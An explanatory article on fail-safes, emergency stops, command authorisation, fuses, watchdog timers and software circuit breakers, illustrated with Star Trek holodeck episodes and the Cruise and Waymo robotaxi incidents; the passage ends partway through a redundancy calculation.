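# Fail-safes, off switches and command locks in autonomous systems

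## What fail-safes, off switches and command locks are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for stretches of time without a person directing each step, such as a driverless train, a trading program or an AI agent. Its builders must give people a way to stop it and must prevent unauthorized people and programs from commanding it. Fail-safes and off switches provide the means to stop it, and command locks block unauthorized commands by checking each order before the system carries it out. Two episodes of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* are a convenient running example because both kinds of protection fail in them.

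In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the engineer Geordi La Forge and the android Data play at Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room aboard the starship *Enterprise* that produces solid-seeming simulations. Data knows every Holmes story by heart, so La Forge asks the ship's computer for an adversary able to defeat Data. The computer creates Professor Moriarty. According to Reactor's episode-by-episode column *Star Trek* (2011), Moriarty summons the arch, the doorway through which users talk to the computer, holds the ship's doctor hostage, and transfers control of the ship's attitude (its orientation) to the holodeck. The crew try to shut the holodeck down but cannot because, according to Fandom's episode guide, an override of its protocols is in force. They get the ship back when Moriarty agrees to release it.

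In "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Moriarty returns, and this time he appears to walk out of the holodeck. Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012) explains that Captain Picard and two officers never left the holodeck and that the ship around them is a simulation. Picard speaks his command codes to the simulated ship, hoping to regain control, and Moriarty uses them to take the real one. The recap in All The Tropes' *Star Trek* adds that Moriarty has locked the crew out of ending the program. Picard recovers the ship by using another simulation to make Moriarty believe he has escaped.

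In these stories, the crew cannot end the program, and a character in a game can give orders to the ship. Either fault could occur without the other. Even if the off switch had worked, Moriarty might still have steered the ship until someone pressed it. If there had been no off switch, but nothing inside the room could reach the attitude control, the program would have endangered the people in the room but not the ship. It is therefore worth asking of any autonomous system both whether anyone can stop it and who may command it.

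### Stopping

An off switch, or kill switch, is any control a person can use to stop a system, such as a car's ignition key. An emergency stop is an off switch for immediate danger that takes a single human action, like the red button beside an escalator. A trip is a stop that a device triggers automatically when a measured value crosses a limit. For example, a household circuit breaker cuts the supply when too much current flows.

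It then matters what condition the stop leaves the system in. The safe state is the one in which the system does least harm. For a circular saw that means being stopped, but a freezer full of vaccines has to keep running. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter test, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and even the least harmful condition available can fail it. Standards for automated cars also use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car reaches when it cannot complete its trip, but they disagree on whether this counts as safe. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of the standard ISO 21448 equated it with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two.

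The difference matters on a motorway. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a car that has developed a fault and stopped in a traffic lane. It has stopped as designed, but it is now an obstacle in fast traffic. A remote operator can try to move it to the hard shoulder, but the connection may drop on the way, the faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. They conclude that there may be cases where staying put and moving are both unacceptable. They reason from scenarios, some of which came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so the paper is evidence that such dilemmas can arise but does not show how often they do.

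The *Enterprise* crew face the same difficulty. In the Fandom account, the first officer proposes destroying the simulated characters directly, but Data and La Forge object that this would endanger the hostage's life. Even if the crew had been able to stop the program by force, doing so would not have led to a safe state.

A fail-safe system is built so that a fault or a loss of power puts it into its safe state. In the old railway semaphore, for example, a cable held the signal's arm up at "clear". If the cable broke, the arm fell under its own weight to "danger", so trains would stop even if nobody had noticed the break. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's usage, which Stolte and colleagues cite, a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. The semaphore's design doesn't protect against an arm frozen in the raised position, which still shows "clear".

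### Commanding

An override is a command that replaces the decision of whoever or whatever is in control. A driver who brakes while cruise control is on overrides it. Overrides can rescue people from a faulty machine, but they can also disable a working protection. The holodeck in Star Trek has a "mortality failsafe" to keep users from being killed, but according to the Reactor column, that failsafe has an override.

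That makes it important to know where a command comes from. Authentication is checking who or what sent it, and authorisation is deciding whether that sender may give it. At a cash machine, the card and PIN authenticate the customer, and the bank then decides whether to authorise the withdrawal. It can refuse a customer who enters the correct PIN but has an empty account. The *Enterprise* gets both wrong. Its computer accepts a correct code as proof that the user is the captain, whoever enters it, and in the first episode La Forge's request for an opponent turns out to carry powers over the ship.

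Such checks can protect equipment as well as files. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "access" to include the ability "to control system components and functions", such as a ship's thrusters.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

Whether a failure is safe depends on what needs protecting. Electric door locks, for example, come in two kinds. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power fails, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked.

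Stairwell doors need fail-safe locks. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a guide for people who specify door hardware, since revised for the 2024 building codes, explains that electrified stairwell locks must release on a power failure, on a fire alarm in an area the stairs serve, or on a signal from the emergency services. People on the stairs can then go back into the building and look for another exit. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms need fail-secure locks, which stay locked when the power fails. The US National Institutes of Health's technical bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) requires fail-secure doors for biocontainment and animal research, provided they also meet the rules on escape.

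Fail-safe and fail-secure normally describe whether a door can be opened from the outside when the power fails, so that proviso is less contradictory than it looks. On most doors, people inside can still leave by turning the lever or pushing the bar, whichever lock the door has. iDigHardware rejects making every lock fail-safe, because anyone could then enter the building during a power failure, and a security breach can endanger the occupants too. An electric strike (a powered catch in the frame that holds the latch) on a fire door must be fail-secure, because the door has to stay latched during a fire to protect lives.

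Computer security also uses the terms *fail safe* and *fail secure*. NIST's definitions, which go back to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), include the drawback of each. A system that fails safe shuts down in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life, but the failure might still compromise security. A system that fails secure keeps its secure state, but the failure might still cause damage.

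For a program that checks permissions, the usual advice is to fail secure. The guidance on STIG Viewer (2023), a site that republishes security requirements for US government software, is to handle a failure the same way as a refusal. If the function that tests authentication or authorisation hits an error, it should return "false", which blocks the command. Confusingly, the same guidance describes this as failing to a "known safe state". A refusal is safe for the data and access that the guidance is meant to protect.

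A ship like the *Enterprise* would need both kinds. The holodeck should end its simulation when its controls fail, and the command-code check should refuse everyone when it fails.

### Systems that must keep running

Some systems cannot safely stop when a fault occurs. An automatic landing system, for example, cannot safely switch off when the aircraft is in fog a few metres above the runway. Designers make such systems fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, calls an automatic landing system fail-operational if the part that remains after a failure can complete the approach, the flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) and the landing.

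The usual way to achieve this is to carry spares that are already running. *AC 120-28B*, an older circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists typical arrangements, such as two autopilots with built-in monitoring, which leave one working after a failure, or three autopilots, which leave two. The remaining two can be compared to guard against a "hardover", in which a fault drives a control surface to the end of its travel.

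Stolte and colleagues bring these terms into one scheme. For a given combination of faults *f*, they define *o(f)* as 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. Where *o(f)* is 1, they compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, that a fault-free system should deliver.

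| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A landing system that loses one autopilot and still lands the aircraft normally |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | A car engine in "limp home" mode, running at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | A semaphore arm that drops to "danger" |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | A semaphore arm stuck at "clear" |

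In one worked example, two motors, A and B, turn the wheels of a car with electronic steering. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism makes it stop exerting any force, so motor A has failed safe. If motor B alone can supply the full range of force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A system can therefore be unsafe even when each of its parts fails safe, because if both motors stopped exerting force at once, each would have failed as its designers intended, but the car would have no steering.

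These definitions are still in use. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies them to remotely driven vehicles, where the fault is the loss of the connection between the car and the operator's station.

### Missed stops and false stops

Any stopping device can make two errors. A missed stop is a failure to halt the system when there is danger. A false stop halts the system when there is no danger, because of a fault, a mistake or an attack. A circuit breaker misses a stop if it keeps supplying power while a cable overheats, and makes a false stop if it cuts the power when somebody starts the vacuum cleaner.

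Automated cars can drive on when they should stop, and they can stop when they don't need to. In some of Kröger and Brettin's scenarios, the car would have kept driving under conditions that broke the traffic rules or lay outside its design, which led them to ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. They also want to prevent a passenger from ending automated driving by accidentally brushing against the driver's controls. Their list of nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop itself includes short interruptions of the radio link, such as dead spots. A car that stops for a dead spot on an empty, dry road has probably made a false stop.

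Reducing one error often increases the other, because a trip compares a reading with a limit, and readings from dangerous and harmless situations usually overlap. If the designer lowers the limit, the device catches more real dangers but also reacts to more harmless peaks. Raising the limit does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the designer needs a measurement that separates danger from normal running more cleanly, which may be expensive or may not exist.

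The *Enterprise* had a reading of this kind when its computer created Moriarty. According to Fandom, an officer on the bridge noticed a power surge, but it soon passed and nobody investigated. An automatic shutoff triggered by power surges could have ended the program before Moriarty did anything, but it would also have ended other people's programs whenever the power fluctuated for an ordinary reason.

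How many false stops a designer should accept depends on how much harm each one does. A false stop on a saw loses a minute's work, so the threshold for stopping can be low, but on a road it can cause a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, treats stopping on the shoulder as the standard fail-safe response, but warns that in "non-compliant scenarios" the manoeuvre might cause a collision.

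Deliberate false stops are a harder problem because they also raise the question of who may command the system to stop. An attacker can halt the system at will if anyone may press the off switch, but if the switch is behind a lock that blocks everyone when it fails, someone with good reason to stop the machine may be unable to.

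## How an emergency stop brings a machine to rest

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. If a worker on a conveyor line sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers and hits the button, the motor loses power almost at once and a brake closes on the shaft. Most industrial machines use a similar chain of parts to do this.

### From the button to the brake

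While the conveyor runs, a small current flows through the button. The contacts inside are "normally closed", meaning they touch and conduct current until someone presses the button. A rigid link joins the button's head to the contacts, so pressing it can force them apart even if they have stuck together. A latch then holds the button down so the worker can let go and help.

The button has two such contacts, each in its own loop of wire, or channel. Both channels lead to a safety relay, a device that keeps the machine powered only while current arrives through both of them. When the current in either channel stops, the relay cuts the supply to the coils of two contactors, which are heavy switches on the motor's power line. Springs then pull the contactors open. The contactors sit one after the other on the line, so either one can cut power to the motor by itself.

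Without power, a motor may coast and a hoist may drop its load, so many machines also have a brake. In the usual design, an electromagnet holds back the brake's springs while the machine runs. When the power goes off, the magnet releases the springs, and they clamp the shaft.

The machine therefore runs only while it receives current, so a cut cable, a loose terminal or a dead power supply stops it just as pressing the button does. Old railway semaphores likewise dropped to "danger" when a cable broke. If the button instead sent a current to stop the machine, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody pressed the button and the machine kept running.

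If a crushed cable lets two conductors touch, current can flow around the button, and pressing it no longer interrupts that channel. The second channel still stops the machine. The relay also compares the two channels, and if only one goes dead, it blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. Many relays send short test pulses down each channel, because a pulse that appears in the wrong one reveals a short circuit between them. The relay also monitors the contactors. If one has welded shut, the other cuts the power, and the relay blocks the next start. Without this monitoring, the first fault could stay hidden until a second one disabled the stop. Calculations of how much safety the duplicate parts add depend on finding faults in time.

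To restart the conveyor, someone twists or pulls the button to unlatch it, presses a separate reset button, and then gives a start command.

A button wired like this would have helped the crew of the *Enterprise*. The override that kept them from ending the program was a computer setting, and no setting can make current flow through an open contact. They would still have had to consider how cutting the power would affect the hostage.

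### What the standard requires

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the international rules for emergency stop buttons. It specifies what the stop has to achieve, while another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the wiring. The main rules are in clauses 4.1.1.1 to 4.1.1.6.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may work on the parts it stopped. The reset must not start the machine. Restarting has to be a separate decision, because whoever resets the button may not know that a colleague still has an arm in the machine.

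ISO also classes the button as a complementary measure that cannot replace guards and other safeguards, which makes sense because somebody has to notice the danger before pressing it. The button doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start either. A fitter who climbs into the machine needs to isolate the power and lock the isolator, so that nobody can undo the stop by twisting a button.

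The stop must not create new hazards, so some equipment may have to keep running. The standard's example is a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism. If the stop switched off an electromagnetic chuck along with the motor, the chuck could release a heavy piece of steel that was still spinning.

Under clause 4.1.1.6, the decision to press must "not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who has to wonder whether the stop will ruin a batch or drop a load may hesitate for too long. The designer has to consider those effects beforehand, so that pressing is always the right response to an emergency. This works for a conveyor because a stationary conveyor is nearly always safer than a moving one.

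The 2015 text is the third edition and replaced one from 2006. It was still the published edition in April 2026, although ISO had opened a periodic review on 15 October 2025. After such a review, ISO can keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine, according to what happens to the power to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it).

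| Category | What happens to the power | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | A conveyor that friction or a spring brake soon halts | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on while the motor slows the machine, then goes off | A heavy saw blade that would otherwise coast | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on while the machine slows and after it has stopped | A robot arm holding its position between tasks | No |

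Category 1 can be safer than category 0 even though it leaves the power on for longer, because a motor drive can use that power to slow a heavy blade that might otherwise spin for a minute. Category 1 depends on the drive working, so designers commonly add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the drive has finished stopping the machine. According to a summary published with ISO's standard, the choice between the two categories depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

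A category 2 stop is useful in normal production because the machine holds its position and can resume quickly. It is unsuitable for an emergency because, unlike categories 0 and 1, it leaves the motor powered after the stop. A software error, a failed sensor or a stray signal could move the arm again while someone is reaching in to free a colleague.

### What a button covers

A large plant may have dozens of emergency stops, and whoever presses one needs to know what it will stop. ISO uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that a button stops. The default span is the whole machine, but designers may choose a smaller one where stopping all the linked machinery could create further hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A bakery, for instance, might not want a jam in the packing machine to halt the belt that carries loaves out of a hot oven.

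Smaller spans of control create a risk that someone will press the nearest button and it won't stop the dangerous machine. ISO therefore requires each span to be clearly defined and identifiable, and designers have to consider which part of the machinery is visible and how people would recognise a danger there. Spans may overlap, so two buttons can stop the same stretch of conveyor.

The span of an emergency stop would also matter on the *Enterprise*. It would be too narrow if the button shut off the holodeck's images but left its link to the attitude control working, and too wide if the button shut down the whole ship, including the air supply the crew need.

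### Dead-man's handles and wireless buttons

An emergency stop works only if someone can press it. A train driver who collapses alone in the cab cannot, so many trains have a dead-man's handle or pedal, which the driver must keep held down for the train to move. Releasing it applies the brakes. The bar on a lawnmower's handle works the same way.

A dead-man's handle or pedal may fail to stop the machine if the driver slumps onto it, or wedges it in place because holding it is tiring. People who work close to a robot often use an improved version, a three-position grip switch that lets the robot move only while the switch is held in the middle position. A startled person may let go or clench their fist, and either action stops the robot. A bystander who sees the danger first can't use either device to stop the machine, so machines with a dead-man's control usually need ordinary emergency stops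 too.

Crane operators and others who walk around with their controls may carry a wireless stop button. With no wire to carry a steady current, the handset sends a steady stream of coded messages, and the receiver on the machine keeps the power on only while fresh messages arrive. The receiver cuts the power if the operator presses the button or walks out of range, or if the handset's battery goes flat.

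The designer has to decide how long a gap in the messages the receiver should tolerate. If it waits half a second, a machine moving at one metre per second can travel half a metre before it begins to stop. A shorter wait reduces that distance but causes more false stops from brief interference. Someone can also stop the machine deliberately by jamming the radio.

A wireless stop button can also mislead people, because a handset with its battery removed still has a red button that someone may run to in an emergency. Cableless controls have their own standard, EN 62745 (2017), which refers to the ISO standard on emergency stops.

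### Machines with no simple "off"

ISO's emergency stop rules do not apply to machines where stopping would not reduce the risk. Some of these machines keep people alive by running, and others remain dangerous after they stop.

An aircraft's safe state is parked on the ground. To reach it from flight, the aircraft must lose height and speed gradually, which requires working controls. The crew can shut down a burning engine, but a button that switched off everything would also disable the controls they need to land.

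A ventilator moves air for a patient who may be unable to breathe alone. If it fails, it should sound an alarm and open a valve to the room so that a patient who can breathe a little can draw in air. The failure is survivable because staff then take over the ventilator's work with a hand-squeezed bag.

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown ends the chain reaction within seconds, but no switch can stop the radioactive material already in the fuel from decaying and giving off heat. The reactor therefore needs cooling after shutdown to stay safe. The decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, roughly 1 per cent an hour later and about half a per cent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away five or six litres of water every second. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut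 down when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut off power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

In each of these cases the designer can still provide controls that stop part of the machine, such as one engine or the chain reaction, but not a button that anyone may press without thinking about the consequences.

### Minimal risk condition

A driverless car is harder to classify, because standing still is safe in a parking space but dangerous in a fast lane. BSI, the British standards body, defines the car's minimal risk condition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The reasons for abandoning a journey can include a breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or leaving the conditions the car was designed for. A stop that the car triggers itself is a trip rather than an emergency stop.

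Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that some other action might carry less risk. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in the lane, neither of which gets the car out of the way of traffic.

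UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The regulations use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* expects the car to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there can depend on the situation. The rules still have a gap about where the car should stop. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the vehicle engineers' association SAE two months before the vote, noted that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop or require companies to report that a car had stopped in one.

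### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The most detailed account is in a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, and the public version has many redactions, but the analysis is still critical of the company on the point relevant to this section.

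The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it reached the pedestrian, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a person should have made the car perform an emergency stop and stay where it was. But the laser sensors used to locate the impact had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but an error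 in its map led the software to reject the position.

A separate check on the car's condition ended the movement. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into one of its "degraded states". Cruise had ranked these states by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car was to pull over at the roadside. With a worse one, it was to slow down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and with the worst, it was to stop quickly in its lane. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software stopped the car because of a suspected wheel problem. It had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the car but never classified or tracked them.

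The car carried out its planned manoeuvre in a situation that its software had misclassified. Exponent found no hardware failure or ordinary software fault. Duplicate channels and a monitored relay would not have helped, because they protect against broken parts.

Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's permission to move after it lost track of a person it had probably just hit. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. ISO 13850 requires a stopped machine to stay stopped until a person resets it. The standard doesn't govern a car's own braking, but this rule would have prevented the dragging.

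Cruise changed the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, the updated car would have remained stationary in the same incident. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles by then, too few to test that estimate well. The company had paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, closed its investigation in its *ODI Resume* (2025).

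### The Waymo cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in front of junctions and others in the middle of them, so drivers had to swerve around the stopped cars.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks had failed too, and linked the incident to the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The company says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.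 So many lights were out that these requests formed a queue.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the period from noon to 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63.

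That count is a poor measure of how much traffic the waiting cars blocked, because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour and leaves out any stop shorter than two minutes. The effect on the emergency services is even less certain. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative told a hearing on 9 January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. In its written filing three weeks later, Waymo declined to speculate and mentioned only two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

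Each car was following a cautious rule, similar to the one Koopman wanted for Cruise, to stay put when uncertain until a person had checked. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. They failed here because a single cause made the whole fleet need checks at the same moment, and there were too few people to answer quickly. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

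Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also tell cars that their region has a blackout, so they need to ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the benefit depends on how reliably the software handles them. The California Public Utilities Commission has continued to ask about such events. When Waymo applied for a further approval in 2026, commission staff requested more information, and in May the company submitted its procedures for keeping riders safe during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

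## Fuses, automatic trips and watchdogs

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button in time. A short circuit can set a cable on fire before anyone can react, and a frozen program may show no outward sign that it has stopped. Designers use trips for dangers like these because they activate automatically.

### How a fuse melts

The fuse is the simplest electrical trip. Littelfuse's *Fuseology Design Guide*, a manufacturer's handbook, describes fuses as current-sensitive devices that protect a circuit by melting under overload. A thin piece of metal inside the fuse carries all the circuit's current, so the current stops when the metal melts.

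The heat a current produces in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heating. In a sudden surge, almost none of the heat has time to escape, so the fuse melts when the current squared, multiplied by the time, reaches a certain value. Engineers write this value as *I*²*t* and measure it in ampere-squared seconds (A²s). Littelfuse finds it for each design by sending a pulse of current through the fuse and timing how long it takes to melt.

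A fuse with a melting value of 100 A²s that carries 100 amperes will melt after 100 ÷ 100² = 0.01 seconds. At 200 amperes it takes a quarter of that time. After the fuse melts, an electric arc carries the current across the gap for a moment, so the fuse clears the fault slightly later than it melts. AutomationDirect's *Fuse Construction and Operation* therefore defines melting *I*²*t* separately from clearing *I*²*t*, which covers the whole time from the start of the fault until the current stops.

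The rule doesn't work for small, long-lasting currents. By the formula, a steady 10 amperes would melt this fuse in one second, but in practice the heat escapes into the holder and wires, so the fuse may carry 10 amperes for years.

Fuses can also cause false stops, because many machines draw a surge of current when they start normally. Each surge heats and stretches the fuse's metal, which gradually weakens it. According to Littelfuse's *Fuse Selection Guide*, a fuse can withstand about 100,000 pulses at 22 per cent of its melting value, but only about 100 at 48 per cent, with at least ten seconds between pulses for cooling. If a motor draws 30 amperes for 20 milliseconds whenever it starts, each start uses 18 A²s, which the fuse in the example can withstand almost indefinitely. If it drew 50 amperes for the same time, each start would use 50 A²s, and ten starts a day might blow the fuse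 in less than a fortnight even though nothing was wrong.

### Which fuse blows first

A building usually has a large fuse or breaker where the supply comes in and smaller ones on each branch. If a kettle's cord short-circuits, the fault current flows through both the kettle's own fuse and the main one. Only the kettle's fuse should blow, so that the lights and the freezer stay on. Engineers call this selectivity, or coordination. It limits what a fuse shuts down, just as the span of control limits what an emergency stop shuts down.

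To ensure that only the smaller fuse blows, the designer chooses fuses so that the smaller one clears the fault before the larger one starts to melt. Both fuses carry the same surge for the same time, so the designer only needs to compare their I²t values (current squared multiplied by time). If the kettle's fuse clears at 150 A²s and the main fuse melts at 500 A²s, only the kettle's fuse blows. If the main fuse melted at 120 A²s, it could melt while the smaller fuse was still arcing, and the building would lose power.

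### Breakers that reset

A fuse has to be replaced after it melts. A circuit breaker is reusable because it opens a pair of contacts instead. In a typical household breaker, a two-metal strip bends as a moderate overload warms it, and an electromagnet reacts to the much larger current of a short circuit. Either one releases a latch, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. In a good design, the contacts open even if someone is holding the handle in the "on" position.

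A circuit breaker is more convenient than a fuse and removes the temptation to replace a blown fuse with a bigger one or a piece of wire. But it also makes it easy to keep restoring the power without looking for the fault. Its moving parts can seize, and a seized breaker looks the same as a working one until there is a short circuit. An electrician can check for this by tripping the breaker on purpose. The same test would destroy a fuse, so manufacturers test samples and rely on the rest of the batch being alike.

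### Fuses inside chips

Chip makers use fuses to block commands. An electronic fuse is a microscopic link in a chip that a deliberate pulse of current can break. The chip reads an intact link as 0 and a broken one as 1, and no software can turn the 1 back into a 0. (Engineers also use the name "eFuse" for a resettable component that limits the current on a power line, which behaves more like a breaker.)

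One use of a fuse is to disconnect a product's debugging port. Engineers need this port during development to halt the processor, read its memory and change its programs. An attacker who bought the finished product could do the same, so the factory burns the fuse before shipping the product.

Fuses can also block old software. Suppose version 1 of a phone's system software has a security hole and version 2 closes it. A thief could reinstall version 1, which still carries the manufacturer's genuine digital signature, and then use the hole. To prevent this, version 2 burns a fuse when it is installed. Each time the phone starts, the chip counts its burned fuses and rejects any software whose version number is too low. Microsoft used fuses this way in its Xbox 360 games console.

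Nobody can undo a burned fuse, so mistakes are permanent as well. If version 2 turns out to have a serious fault, the owner cannot go back to version 1. The manufacturer also can't use the debugging port to examine returned products, which is why some chips keep the port but require a cryptographic key. The fuses are also vulnerable to attack, and security researchers have bypassed checks like these by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply while it was reading its settings.

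### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer reacts when an expected signal fails to arrive, whereas a fuse reacts to an excess, such as too much current. A dead-man's handle works similarly to a watchdog, stopping a train when the driver lets go. The watchdog counts down and resets the computer if it reaches zero. A program that is working properly keeps restarting the count. The watchdog usually has its own clock, so it keeps running if the processor's clock fails.

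An industrial oven's program might read the temperature, adjust the heater and restart a 100-millisecond watchdog timer every 10 milliseconds. If the program freezes with the heater on, the watchdog resets the processor within a tenth of a second. The designer also has to make the heater switch off during the reset, because restarting a computer does not by itself put the equipment it controls into a safe state.

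A watchdog's protection depends on where the program restarts its count. Programmers sometimes put the restart in a timer interrupt, a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals regardless of its other work. The interrupt may then go on restarting the count while the main program is stuck. It is safer to restart the count only after every important task has reported finishing its round. Some watchdogs also trip if the restart comes too early, which catches a program that is skipping part of its work.

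A watchdog with a short time limit catches a freeze sooner but causes false stops when the computer is just busy. If the cause of the freeze remains after the reset, the computer may keep resetting forever. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder lander kept resetting itself because a minor task was holding up an important one, and a check in the software treated the delay as a failure. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent a correction. Where no one can correct the fault, designers often limit the number of restarts, after which the machine stays in its safe state.

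A watchdog can detect that a program has frozen, but not that it is doing the wrong thing. Moriarty's program never froze, so a watchdog on the holodeck would not have stopped him.

### Software circuit breakers

Large online services consist of many programs that send requests to one another. If one slows down, the programs that depend on it can fail. Suppose a shop's website sends 200 requests a second to a payment service and waits up to 10 seconds for each answer. If the payment service stops answering, about 2,000 requests will soon be waiting. They may use up the website's memory, so that customers can't even look at the goods. Automatic retries then add to the load on the payment service while it is recovering.

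A software circuit breaker is code that sits between two programs and cuts off requests from one to the other. Its three states take their names from electrical switches, where "closed" means current can flow.

| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures, for example half of the last 20 requests, open the breaker |
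| Open | They fail at once, without reaching the other service | After a set time, such as 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few go through as a trial | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

While the breaker is open, the website can show an apology or save the order for later. The website is then fail-degraded, in Stolte and colleagues' terms for cars, because the shop still works with one function missing.

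The half-open state lets the system recover without the manual reset that an emergency stop needs. A failed payment request rarely puts anyone in physical danger, and an automatic trial carries little risk. A designer who uses the pattern in software that moves money or equipment has to consider whether a trial request could itself do harm.

### How much a second channel helps

A trip can fail too, and engineers estimate how often with simple arithmetic. Suppose a boiler has a device that shuts off the burner when the pressure gets too high. The device sometimes fails dangerously without anyone noticing, for example because its sensor has stuck at a normal reading. Such failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, or about once in 114 years. A technician tests the device once a year, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours.

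Just after a test the device is known to work. The probability that it has failed then grows steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test. The pressure may rise at any time in the year, so the figure that matters is the average:

one channel: λ*T* ÷ 2 = 0.0044

The device would miss about one dangerous rise in 230. Now suppose the boiler has two such devices, or channels, and either one can shut off the burner. The burner stays on only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of this at time *t* after a test is (λ*t*)², and its average over the year is:

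two channels, either able to trip: (λ*T*)² ÷ 3 = 0.000026

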